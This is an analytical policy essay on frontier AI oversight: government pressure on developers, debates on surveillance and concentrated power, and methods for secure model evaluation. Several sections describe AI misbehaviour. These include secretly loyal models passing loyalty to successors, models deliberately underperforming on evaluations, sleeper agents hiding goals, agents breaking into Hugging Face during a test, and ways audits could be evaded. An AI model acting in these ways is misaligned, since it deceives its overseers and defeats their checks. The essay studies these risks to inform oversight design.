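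The dispute is mixed evidence for the premise that companies yield before a court can rule. Anthropic didn't accept the Pentagon's terms, and the California court blocked one designation while the case continued. But that court took almost six months to reach a final ruling, and the D.C. Circuit took almost seven. Fable 5 was off the market for less than three weeks. A lawsuit as slow as the Pentagon case would have been useless against that kind of order unless a judge had quickly suspended the order.

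### Interference with testing bodies

A government can also influence oversight by choosing who runs the tests. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, started as CAISI's director on a Monday in April 2026 and was out by Thursday. *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (Slashdot, 2026) relays the Washington Post's account, in which anonymous sources said the White House forced him out because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department said only that it had decided to go in another direction. It also describes Burns as still onboarding, so the two accounts disagree on whether he had fully started.

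His successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after three months. Quartz (2026) reports that the department gave no reason and named the head of its standards institute as acting director. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the commerce secretary about the turnover. Khanna (2026) said "many believe" that hostility to Anthropic had driven Burns's removal. This fairly describes a suspicion but isn't evidence for it. Khanna also asked why CAISI had recently stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

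It may be reasonable to keep a developer's recent employee from testing its models and those of its competitors, but a conflict-of-interest rule covering former employees of every developer would do so openly. When one person is removed without explanation, the next director learns to avoid annoying the White House. That pressure matters more if a law makes CAISI's findings binding, because whoever controls the director would then control releases.

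City AM and other outlets reported that in September the US administration asked for American agencies to test new models before AISI could, which is a different kind of interference. The administration may have wanted to keep unreleased models from a foreign government until American agencies had checked them, or to make an independent tester wait for Washington's permission. It reportedly reversed itself within weeks, so the request may also have been poorly considered.

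In *Locked Down*, Leicht calls the American moves of this period "mad executive scrambles" and thinks they are neither malicious nor planned. But he adds that although the government often partly reverses them, some of the change usually remains, and it is always towards more secrecy and more concentrated power. If he is right, developers could lose much of their independence without any official intending to coerce them.

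| Episode | Documented or officially confirmed | Alleged or disputed | Power used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | The order, its scope, and its end on 30 June | Whether the jailbreak was serious; whether earlier quarrels influenced the response | Export controls |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI limited the launch at the government's request | Whether OpenAI felt free to refuse | Informal request |
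| Pentagon designations, from March 2026 | Both designations; one court win and one loss for Anthropic | Whether the Pentagon punished speech or a contract refusal | Procurement law |
| Burns's removal, April 2026 | The department replaced him within days | Whether his work for Anthropic was the reason | Control of appointments |
| AISI's access, September 2026 | Press reports of a request and of its reversal | Whether the aim was security or control | Informal request |

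### Whether a testing law would narrow the power or add to it

Supporters of a mandate have a good reply, which is that none of these episodes involved a testing statute, so they show how governments put pressure on developers without one. Chilson, who criticised the gaps in the June order, conceded that the informal approach before it might already have been open to arbitrary use. A law could replace phone calls and unexplained letters with published criteria, deadlines and written reasons. Anthropic wants such a law, although it has suffered more from the present arrangements than any other developer.

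A government can choose whichever power suits it. If a new law limited safety reviews to 30 days but left export controls unchanged, officials who wanted a longer delay could use those instead. The new law would protect developers only if it also restricted the older powers, or if judges became suspicious when officials bypassed the proper process.

The Pentagon cases come closest to testing how much a statute's wording matters. On the same facts, the designation failed under a law about an "adversary" but succeeded under a law about "any person". Different judges decided the two cases, so the wording may not explain the whole difference, but the D.C. Circuit did rely on the wording. A testing law that let an authority block any model posing "a risk to national security" would be closer to the "any person" law.

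Even a well-worded law may not protect developers. The Supply Chain Security Act requires the government to follow certain procedures before it excludes a supplier, and the Pentagon didn't follow them. The D.C. Circuit called this a harmless error, meaning one that did not affect the result. This should worry companies that count on a right to be heard before a release decision, because a hearing after the launch date may help them very little.

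Denying the government the power to stop releases also has dangers. The Common Dreams essay argues that fines and compensation work only for harms that someone can pay for afterwards, and that a catastrophe is not one of them. If that is right, some authority must be able to stop a release in advance, and that power necessarily gives it leverage over developers.

The best evidence of such a law's effect would be how often the government still used export controls or procurement against developers that had passed the official tests. If it stopped doing so, the law would probably have narrowed the government's discretion. The law would have given the government another way to pressure developers if these actions continued, or if approvals came with conditions unrelated to the danger, such as military contract terms.

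Waiting times would also help outsiders detect coercion. If decisions on models with similar test results took 20 days for developers on good terms with the government and 45 days for those that had recently sued it, the gap would be hard to explain on safety grounds. But with only a handful of frontier developers, one difficult model could produce the same gap by chance. Outsiders would therefore also need to read the reasons for each decision and check them against criteria the authority had published before it knew whose model was next.

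## Whether oversight prevents or helps a seizure of power

If a government uses a release decision to extract a military contract, voters or judges can later undo the damage. The larger fear is that a state, a company or a few people could use AI far more capable than today's to dominate others lastingly. Some opponents of mandates think oversight would give a would-be tyrant better tools, while some supporters think nobody would notice a tyrant preparing to seize power without inspectors to look for it.

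### Bostrom's argument for surveillance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and technologies can't be un-invented. The hypothesis is that continued progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes enough. At present, states have a limited ability to stop individuals from causing harm and to cooperate with each other, and people have a wide range of motives. How much of this would have to change depends on the technology. Bostrom thinks changing people's motives would give only very partial protection, so he looks mainly to preventive policing, global governance or both.

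Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't keep the method secret, because other scientists would rediscover it, and they couldn't rid the world of glass and metal. Punishment wouldn't deter everyone either. Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". Halving their number might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because very few of them would be enough if the technology were sufficiently destructive.

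Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which in a world of 8 billion means more than 8,000 people. If 8,000 people each made an attempt and the police stopped 99.9% of them, eight would succeed. If a single success could destroy civilisation, the police would need about a 99.9987% chance of stopping each attempt to have a 90% chance of stopping them all. Bostrom therefore concludes that states would have to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing such an attack.

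Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around their neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and sends anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both automated systems and people monitor the officers for abuse. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP.

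This shows what complete protection might require, but Bostrom doesn't say governments should build it. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that an overall judgment would have to include the "very serious potential downsides" of such powers. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* quotes his conclusion that there is a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance, meaning one that other reasons could outweigh. A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, quotes his view that this reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

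Overseeing frontier models would require much less surveillance than this. Bostrom himself suggests narrower measures for biology, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting everyone buy a synthesis machine. A developer that keeps its model's weights private and watches for misuse is in a similar position to those companies. It can refuse a dangerous request, but it can't stop people who get the same help elsewhere.

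### Caplan's warning about tyranny

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan worries more about world government than about the global catastrophes it is meant to prevent. On Econlib (2008), he gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years, though he admits that this involves guesswork. He argues that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could easily prepare the way for this greater threat.

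The main totalitarian regimes of the past didn't last very long, as Caplan notes on Econlib (2005). The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives. In his chapter, Caplan asks whether a more stable regime could emerge.

Caplan and Bostrom could both be right. Suppose a worldwide monitoring scheme would cut the chance of devastation this century by one percentage point but raise the chance of Caplan's thousand-year tyranny by half a point. The scheme would be worthwhile only if devastation were more than half as bad as the tyranny. Bostrom counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation. That would be horrific, but the survivors might recover within a few generations, whereas the tyranny would last more than thirty. A small increase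 in the risk of tyranny could therefore cancel out a larger gain in safety.

These numbers are invented. Caplan's warning is a serious objection to a world authority that can switch off chips, but a weak one to a national law that makes developers publish their test results.

### Howard's case against restricting models

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard argues that restrictions would concentrate power even without a world government. He was replying to Anderljung and colleagues, who had proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models.

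Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, just as nobody can make a pen or a computer that can't be misused. A regulator who wants certainty will therefore allow the public only a restricted service. But people with the full model can retrain it, study its weights and use it to build the next model faster, so their lead over everyone else grows.

Anyone who wants power then has a strong reason to get the full model. Large companies and governments can train their own, which Howard thought would cost about $100 million. Others can steal one, bribe or blackmail someone who has access, or seek jobs in the organisations that control it. So unrestricted AI ends up with people who are very rich or have few scruples. Howard adds that a board licensing new models could become the most powerful group in the world.

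He would instead regulate high-risk uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and support open models so that many more people could look for and respond to threats.

His argument is strongest against rules on who may build or release a model. A law that only requires tests and published results doesn't give the weights to anyone new. Much of the concentration he describes also comes from commercial choices, since OpenAI was already offering GPT-4 only through a restricted service. Licensing would add to that concentration by making it harder for new developers to enter and blocking some open releases.

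A recent incident at OpenAI casts doubt on one of Howard's premises, that developing a model can't be harmful because models do no harm until someone uses them. During an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and some of them ran on a model the company never intended to release. Howard could reply that testing a model is a way of using it. But rules on use would then have to cover what happens inside a developer's laboratory, and such rules would be much closer to the regulation he opposes.

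### Why wide release is also dangerous

Howard concedes that open models would reach "Bad Guys" too, but he expects most people to use them to create and protect. Whether that is enough depends on how easily defenders can keep up. One person who finds a software flaw can help protect millions by getting it fixed, but protecting millions from a new pathogen is much harder. Howard suggests securing the equipment an attacker would need, such as benchtop DNA printers, and admits this would be a big job. Attackers could use an open model as soon as it was released, so defenders would need to secure the equipment before then.

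Withholding a harmless model is easier to reverse than releasing a dangerous one, because a developer can release a model a year later but can't recall copies already released, as Meta found with LLaMA. Howard's best answer is that concentrated power is also hard to reverse, especially if those who hold it use the delay to entrench themselves.

Defenders may not have long to prepare, because other developers catch up. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, matching the performance of a training run that costs $1 billion today would take a twenty-seventh of the computation in three years, or about $37 million at today's prices. Restrictions would therefore give defenders a few years unless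 governments extended the restrictions to ever smaller computers.

Howard argues that people could pool their home computers to train a model, so enforcing limits on training would eventually require surveillance of personal computers. Bostrom also thinks complete protection might require surveillance on this scale. They disagree about whether the danger could ever be great enough to justify it.

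### AI that is secretly loyal to its makers

Davidson and colleagues argue that power could also become concentrated because nobody inspects developers. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse an order or expose a plot. AI that surpassed human experts and could control robots might replace these people, and it could be openly loyal to one leader or secretly loyal to someone else. A few people could also gain exclusive access to AI that helps them plan a coup, design weapons or hack into military systems.

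A chief executive could tell the AI systems that do the company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation would build its successors with the same loyalty, and eventually an army might buy robots that the compromised systems designed. If AI has replaced the company's engineers, this might happen without any human noticing. The loyal systems could also deliberately score badly on evaluations, so that outsiders would underestimate what the executive controls.

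In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a hidden loyalty unnoticed, partly because it would take a lot of technical work. This is less reassuring as AI takes over more of that work. They also cite experiments with "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. These experiments show that a model can conceal a goal, but not that it would reliably pass a hidden loyalty through several generations of models. Davidson and colleagues do not say how many leaders would try.

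If such a coup succeeded, the history Caplan cites would be less comforting. Stalin and Mao had human successors who could relax their rule, but a dictator could instruct loyal AI to pursue the same goals indefinitely.

### The proposed audits and disclosures

Davidson and colleagues want governments to require audits of AI models for secret loyalties. Auditors would examine a model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code and its change history, which is more access than outsiders usually get. In one exercise they cite, every team with access to the training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to prompts did not.

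Developers would also make loyalties harder to insert. Different teams would handle different stages of training, and several people would review all the code. They would save a hash of the finished weights in several secure places, so that inspectors could tell if anyone later changed the weights. The hash wouldn't reveal a loyalty inserted during training, so the audits would still be necessary.

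The proposed disclosures cover models that a company uses only internally. Developers would report what these models can do, who uses them, for what purpose and with how much computing power. They would also describe how they intend their models to behave. Details that would help misusers if published should still go to many of the company's employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties and independent auditors. These disclosures go much further than the summaries of internal-use risks that California's SB 53 requires.

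The report suggests that developers avoid keeping a general reduced-safeguard version of each model, because it could help a plotter as well as an evaluator. This conflicts with AISI's request for such a version. Developers could instead fine-tune a version for each evaluation and perhaps delete it afterwards. They could meet both aims by preparing that version before the test began, so that the work didn't use up the testers' limited time.

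An audit is of little use if it is controlled by the leaders it might expose. They could choose the auditors, refuse access on security grounds and suppress the results. If AI systems carry out the audit, they may share the hidden loyalty it is meant to detect. Independent auditors may also fail if one project is so far ahead that nobody outside it has the skills or AI to check its work. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise against merging developers into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. They acknowledge that a merger could improve security and reduce the pressure to race.

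The report acknowledges that a leader seizing power could abolish the audits, but argues that many such people would be opportunists who act only when they see an easy chance. Audits already in place might remove that chance.

### Inspectors who answer to one executive

Suppose a law creates an inspectorate that tests every frontier model with its safeguards reduced and can block its release. The president appoints and dismisses the head of the inspectorate and is the only person who receives its findings.

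This inspectorate could catch a chief executive who had hidden a loyalty in a model, since a president has good reason to stop a rival. It could also stop a release that would help terrorists. But Howard's fear of a licensing board applies fully if the president wants to stay in power for good. The inspectorate would then give the president early access to the most capable models and a way to hold back companies that refused to help. The president could also tell inspectors to ignore a model's secret loyalty to the president.

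CAISI and the NSA are also part of the executive branch, but current US testing arrangements give a president far less control than the imagined law would, because developers take part voluntarily and neither body can use the arrangements to block a release.

### Inspectors who answer to several bodies

Suppose the inspectors send every finding to the president, a court and a legislative committee with members from all major parties, and none of the three can dismiss the inspectors alone. A plotter would need to control all three to hide a finding. If the plotter had an independent 10% chance of controlling each one, the chance of controlling all three would be 0.1%.

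The power to block a release is harder to divide, because a plotter might want either to stop a rival's model or to protect a compromised one. The table uses the same invented 10% for each body.

| Who can block a release | Chance the plotter can stop a rival's safe model | Chance the plotter can protect a compromised model |
|---|---|---|
| The president alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of the three bodies | 27.1% | 0.1% |
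| Any two of the three, acting together | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Only all three together | 0.1% | 27.1% |

A two-of-three rule works fairly well in both directions because the two honest bodies can outvote a captured one. But the assumption that the bodies would be captured independently is doubtful. If one party had a 4% chance of capturing all three at once, every figure in the table would be at least 4%. The bodies would therefore need separate appointments, budgets and technical advisers, since one compromised contractor or AI system could mislead all three. The EU divides influence to some extent by requiring the AI Office to consult the member states' AI Board before it evaluates a model, but the Commission makes the decision.

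Howard would still object that the public had only a restricted service. Davidson and colleagues partly answer this objection by proposing different rules for different abilities. They would usually make AI that helps with strategy widely available, and give hacking abilities first to people who secure critical systems. Few people could use military abilities, and several government bodies would oversee them.

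Bostrom's estimate suggests why this kind of limited sharing could work. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, giving a dangerous ability to 1,000 people carries about a 0.1% chance of including one of them, even without vetting. Releasing it to 100 million people would give it to about 100 such people.

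## Technical ways to inspect a model without exposing it

Testers would be able to use a model's most dangerous abilities even if few other people could. Security procedures, special hardware and cryptography could let them examine the model without being able to copy it. Some of these measures are routine in other industries, but others are still far too slow to use on a frontier model.

### A secure evaluation from start to finish

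Suppose an authority wants to know whether an unreleased model could break into a power company's network, and sends five testers to find out.

The authority first vets the testers by checking their identities, their financial ties and the security of their employer's systems. This keeps out people who plan to steal the model and firms that would probably let it be stolen, but thieves can still target honest testers. In 2026, the evaluator METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key to its account for using public models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. It had just raised about $71 million in funding commitments, and many smaller evaluators will have less to spend on security.

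The testers and the developer agree on what the testers can access. To test whether the model can attack a simulated network, for example, the testers need a version with its classifiers off, but not its weights or training data. Narrow access leaves less to steal and makes it harder to learn how the developer built the model. But it can prevent testers from investigating unexpected results. If the model seems to be failing on purpose, they may need to see its activations, so the agreement should specify who can widen access and how quickly.

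Testers use machines at the developer's site that block downloads and outside connections, or they send a test program to sealed hardware. Both methods make it much harder to take a copy of the model. Testers who work on site will still remember any jailbreaks or training methods they learn, and the developer's staff may see the tests.

A log records who gave which commands, which discourages misuse and helps investigators trace a stolen account. But it also contains the test questions and any attacks that worked. The two sides could encrypt the log so that neither can open it alone. They would still need real-time alerts for signs such as unusual data transfers, which is how AISI noticed its accident in July.

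Next, someone checks what the testers want to take away. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 contains less than 7 bits of information, so even 1,000 scores take up less than a kilobyte. A large model's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes, so nobody could smuggle them out in the scores, but a full transcript could contain a working attack. The developer could still use this check to hide embarrassing results.

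Finally, the developer closes the testers' accounts so that an intruder can't use a forgotten one, and the testers delete their files. But nobody can prove that every copy of a file is gone, so it's safer to keep sensitive files on site than to rely on deletion.

### Who is responsible for each control

In their report for RUSI, Hurel and colleagues recommend controls for each threat. They make developers responsible for all the technical controls. Developers and evaluators share responsibility for the contractual controls and nearly all the procedural ones, and evaluators are not solely responsible for any control.

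| Threat | Technical controls (developer) | Procedural controls (joint, except where noted) | Contractual controls (joint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Watermarked outputs; sealed hardware for weights; no exports | Limited access; session logs; staff screening; rules for storing transcripts | Protection of intellectual property; destruction of data |
| Capability reconstruction | Separated systems; data privacy techniques; interfaces limited to the task | Need-to-know approval; review of query patterns (developer alone) | Non-compete clauses; no logging of answers for distillation |
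| Jailbreak | Isolated fine-tuning; restricted access to components of safety training | Coordinated disclosure; time limits on attacks | Responsible disclosure agreements |
| Weaponisation | Access tiers by clearance or scope | Vetting; coordinated disclosure of dangerous abilities | Deadlines for telling the developer; legal protection for good-faith research |
| Accidental exposure | Sealed hardware; tools that detect data leaks | Security training; plans for unexpected discoveries; a standard for outside access | Incident notification; joint security standards |
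| Stolen credentials | Multi-factor login; hardware keys; minimal privileges | Security training; monitoring for anomalies; a standard for outside access | Breach notification; joint standards; security assessment before access |
| Access persistence | Automatic expiry of credentials | Regular access checks; termination checklists | End dates; termination procedures; identification of dormant accounts |

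The list has no entry for manipulating the model, although the report describes write access as the riskiest kind. Isolated fine-tuning partly fills this gap.

The controls are also designed for access granted under a contract or a memorandum of understanding. An authority that compels access has no reason to sign a developer's non-compete clause, so a law would need its own rules on secrecy, breach notification and deletion. A developer that runs all the technical controls can also usually watch the test, which is a problem for the evaluator.

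### Hiding the tests as well as the model

Most proposals for secure testing protect only the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need privacy too. They say a mutual privacy problem exists when the model's owner and the evaluator each want to hide information that the other needs from them.

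The first overlap often includes the model's internals, its training data and the methods used to build it. The second includes the test questions. The owner doesn't need the questions themselves but does want assurance that testers are staying within the agreed limits, and the simplest way to get it is to watch the testers, which reveals the questions.

Suppose an evaluator has 200 hidden prompts and the model gives dangerous answers to 40 of them. If the developer sees the prompts and trains the model to refuse those 40, the model will score perfectly next time, but it might still give dangerous answers to about a fifth of new prompts. A developer can also game a test knowing only how it is scored. If the score is the share of dangerous requests that a filter catches, a filter that blocks every request, including harmless ones, gets 100%.

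Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the cars recognised the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and weakened the emission controls at other times. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout. It could supply a different version from the one it sells. Giving each version an arbitrary identifier that the developer couldn't reuse for another version would help outsiders check for this without revealing anything about the model.

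Evaluators usually access closed models through an interface that the developer runs, and they have to trust any promise not to log their prompts. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and did not use their fully private set. The proposal by Casper and colleagues to keep weights on the developer's servers has the same weakness, since the developer could watch the tests.

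Protecting only the evaluator is also risky. For example, the EU can make providers switch off logs that could reveal an intruder. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed legal requirement could significantly compromise a model's security.

Keeping a test secret from the developer can also make it worse. After an early audit by METR's predecessor, Anthropic's staff wrote that knowing more about the method would have let them help the auditors find more. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of this benefit from deeper access, even if they had to rediscover things the developer already knew. Whether secrecy helps probably depends on the test. Hidden questions lose their value when the developer sees them, but AISI found jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards while meeting the company's staff almost weekly.

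A neutral intermediary could see both the model and the tests and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but both sides have to trust the intermediary, and the developer has to give up some control. Hardware and cryptography could reduce the need for that trust.

### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is hardware that runs code on data while keeping both hidden from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts what it stores in memory and keeps the keys inside the chip.

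The developer and evaluator would first agree on a program that runs the tests and outputs only a score. The chip loads the program and signs a fingerprint of it with a key from the manufacturer, a step called attestation. After both sides check the signature, the developer sends the chip the key to its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends the key to its encrypted questions. If everything works, neither side sees the other's secrets.

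Enclaves add little to the cost of running a model. In 2024, researchers at Phala, a company that sells this kind of computing, tested enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips with several open models of up to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The enclaves slowed typical queries by less than 7%, and the largest model hardly slowed at all. Frontier models run across many chips, so the connections between chips need protection too. Nvidia has offered this since Blackwell, the generation after the H100.

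The evaluation software is less mature. Bucknall and colleagues describe a 2024 demonstration that could only run benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. An enclave suits a fixed list of questions better than an open-ended search for jailbreaks, because people searching for jailbreaks need to read the answers before deciding what to try next.

Hardware weaknesses published since 2025 also make the seal less reliable. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on protected Intel and AMD server processors that uses equipment costing less than $1,000. The team recovered attestation keys, which let an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, even for work on Nvidia's AI chips. Another group, which included researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, bypassed protections in an older generation of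 memory with a device costing about $50.

Both attacks require physical access to the machine, and manufacturers generally don't promise protection against that. This matters more for an AI evaluation than for a bank renting a server from a cloud company it trusts, because the machine's owner may have a reason to cheat. The evaluator's questions are at risk if the developer hosts the machine, and the weights are at risk if the evaluator does. The two sides could keep the machine in a room that neither can enter alone, with seals that show tampering, but the enclave would then add to physical security rather than replace it.

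### Encrypted computation and cryptographic proofs

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data it can't read. As a toy example, suppose someone hides the numbers 3 and 4 by multiplying each by a secret number, 5. A stranger can add the results, 15 and 20, to get 35 without knowing the original numbers. The owner then divides by 5 to get the sum, 7. Real schemes use far stronger mathematics. An evaluator could use one to send a model encrypted questions and get back encrypted answers that only the evaluator can read. The developer would not have to hand over the weights and could not read the questions.

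Computing on encrypted data is slow. THOR, a system from 2024, took about ten minutes on one graphics chip to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a 2018 language model with only 110 million parameters. Secure multi-party computation, a related method, splits the data among several computers so that none can read it alone. PUMA, a 2023 system that uses this method, took about five minutes per token to run a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take almost 42 hours. Newer systems may be faster, but a cyber test in which an agent writes millions of tokens would require an enormous speedup.

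A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a computation was correct without revealing the secret data that went into it. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It can later prove that a particular answer came from those weights. An outsider could then check that the developer had used the same model in the test and in its product.

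In 2024, zkLLM produced such a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model in less than 15 minutes, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 proofs would take more than ten days on one machine. Inspectors would need fewer proofs if they chose answers to check at random after the developer had given them. If the developer had used a different model for 5% of its answers, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>).

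The proof shows which model gave an answer but not whether the model is safe. It also doesn't hide the test from the model's owner. Bucknall and colleagues examined two proposals for audits based on such proofs, and both proposals assumed that the owner could see the whole audit. As of 2025, they knew of no work on proving that a developer wasn't logging an evaluator's prompts.

For large models, enclaves are much closer to practical use than fully encrypted computation. Neither can replace people who examine how a company trains and uses its models.

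### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published by Apollo Research (2026), builds on Marius Hobbhahn's point that a model can do harm before its release. Apollo adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, and that the danger also depends on how well a company monitors and responds to the model. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the argument, but the timing of the attack supports it.

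OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can get access to intermediate versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on the evaluation. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

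Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days on site and had to leave much of its analysis to AI agents, whose judgment it considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

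The access is still narrower than Altman promised. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security reasons and choose which employees Apollo speaks to. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR proposed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme "much more restrictive" than the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

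Some of these limits are ordinary security measures. An assessor who studies alignment tests doesn't need every employee's messages, and narrow access leaves less to steal. The control over interviews is harder to defend, because the company may not want to put forward employees who know about a problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the company hasn't kept Altman's promise.

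Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic has since announced that it is giving a METR team "employee-like access". METR is less dependent on the companies because it has its own funding, but they still decide whether to let it in.

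Control over publication may matter as much as money. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Apollo obtained the right to explain publicly what limited its work, so readers will at least know about some of the gaps.

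The companies also fear that embedded evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. According to Reuters, they discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Observers would see the evaluators' methods, which recreates the mutual privacy problem. The ban could apply to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR could not work with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and there are few evaluators to replace it.

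Employees may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, an employee who has heard about the case may wait for written permission before mentioning a problem. A law could protect such conversations when held through a secure channel, without letting employees send files to anyone they like.

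If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, they will end in mid-March 2027, so it is too early to judge these arrangements by their findings.

### What arms inspections can teach

Weapons inspectors have long had to check sites without learning all their secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, one member state can request a "challenge inspection" of another that it suspects of cheating. The inspected state must admit the inspectors, but can use "managed access" to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to enter only some buildings, which they choose at random.

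In return, a state that limits access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way. For example, if it won't open a room, it might allow samples from the room's air vents. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists, so inspectors don't learn a company's recipes for other chemicals.

Much of this would work for AI. A developer could hide customer names and unrelated projects, let inspectors choose transcripts at random, and run tests that produce only an agreed result. The duty to offer an alternative would be especially useful, because a developer that refused to show its weights could not simply cite trade secrets and would have to offer something like an enclave test. But no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so governments have rehearsed managed access for these inspections but have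 not used it in a real dispute.

Governments that help with inspections can use them for other aims, as happened in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations set up UNSCOM, a special commission to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It borrowed many of its experts and much of its equipment from governments. In March 1999, Barton Gellman reported in The Washington Post that American intelligence services had used the commission's operations for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without the commission's knowledge. Some of the listening equipment was hidden in the system that relayed pictures from the inspectors' cameras.

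Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, while also obstructing them and concealing parts of its weapons programmes. The inspections still uncovered and destroyed a great deal, but the spying gave Iraq's complaints a basis in fact and made it harder for other governments to defend the commission. In December 1999 the UN replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments.

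An AI inspectorate could employ its own staff, let independent experts examine its equipment, and be barred from passing findings to intelligence agencies for other uses. These safeguards would be difficult to apply to agencies such as the NSA, which have the relevant expertise but also a professional interest in hacking tools. An inspector from such an agency could test whether a model finds unknown software flaws, then keep those flaws for later attacks. To guard against this, the agency could be required to report every flaw to the software's maker, with an outside body checking that it does.

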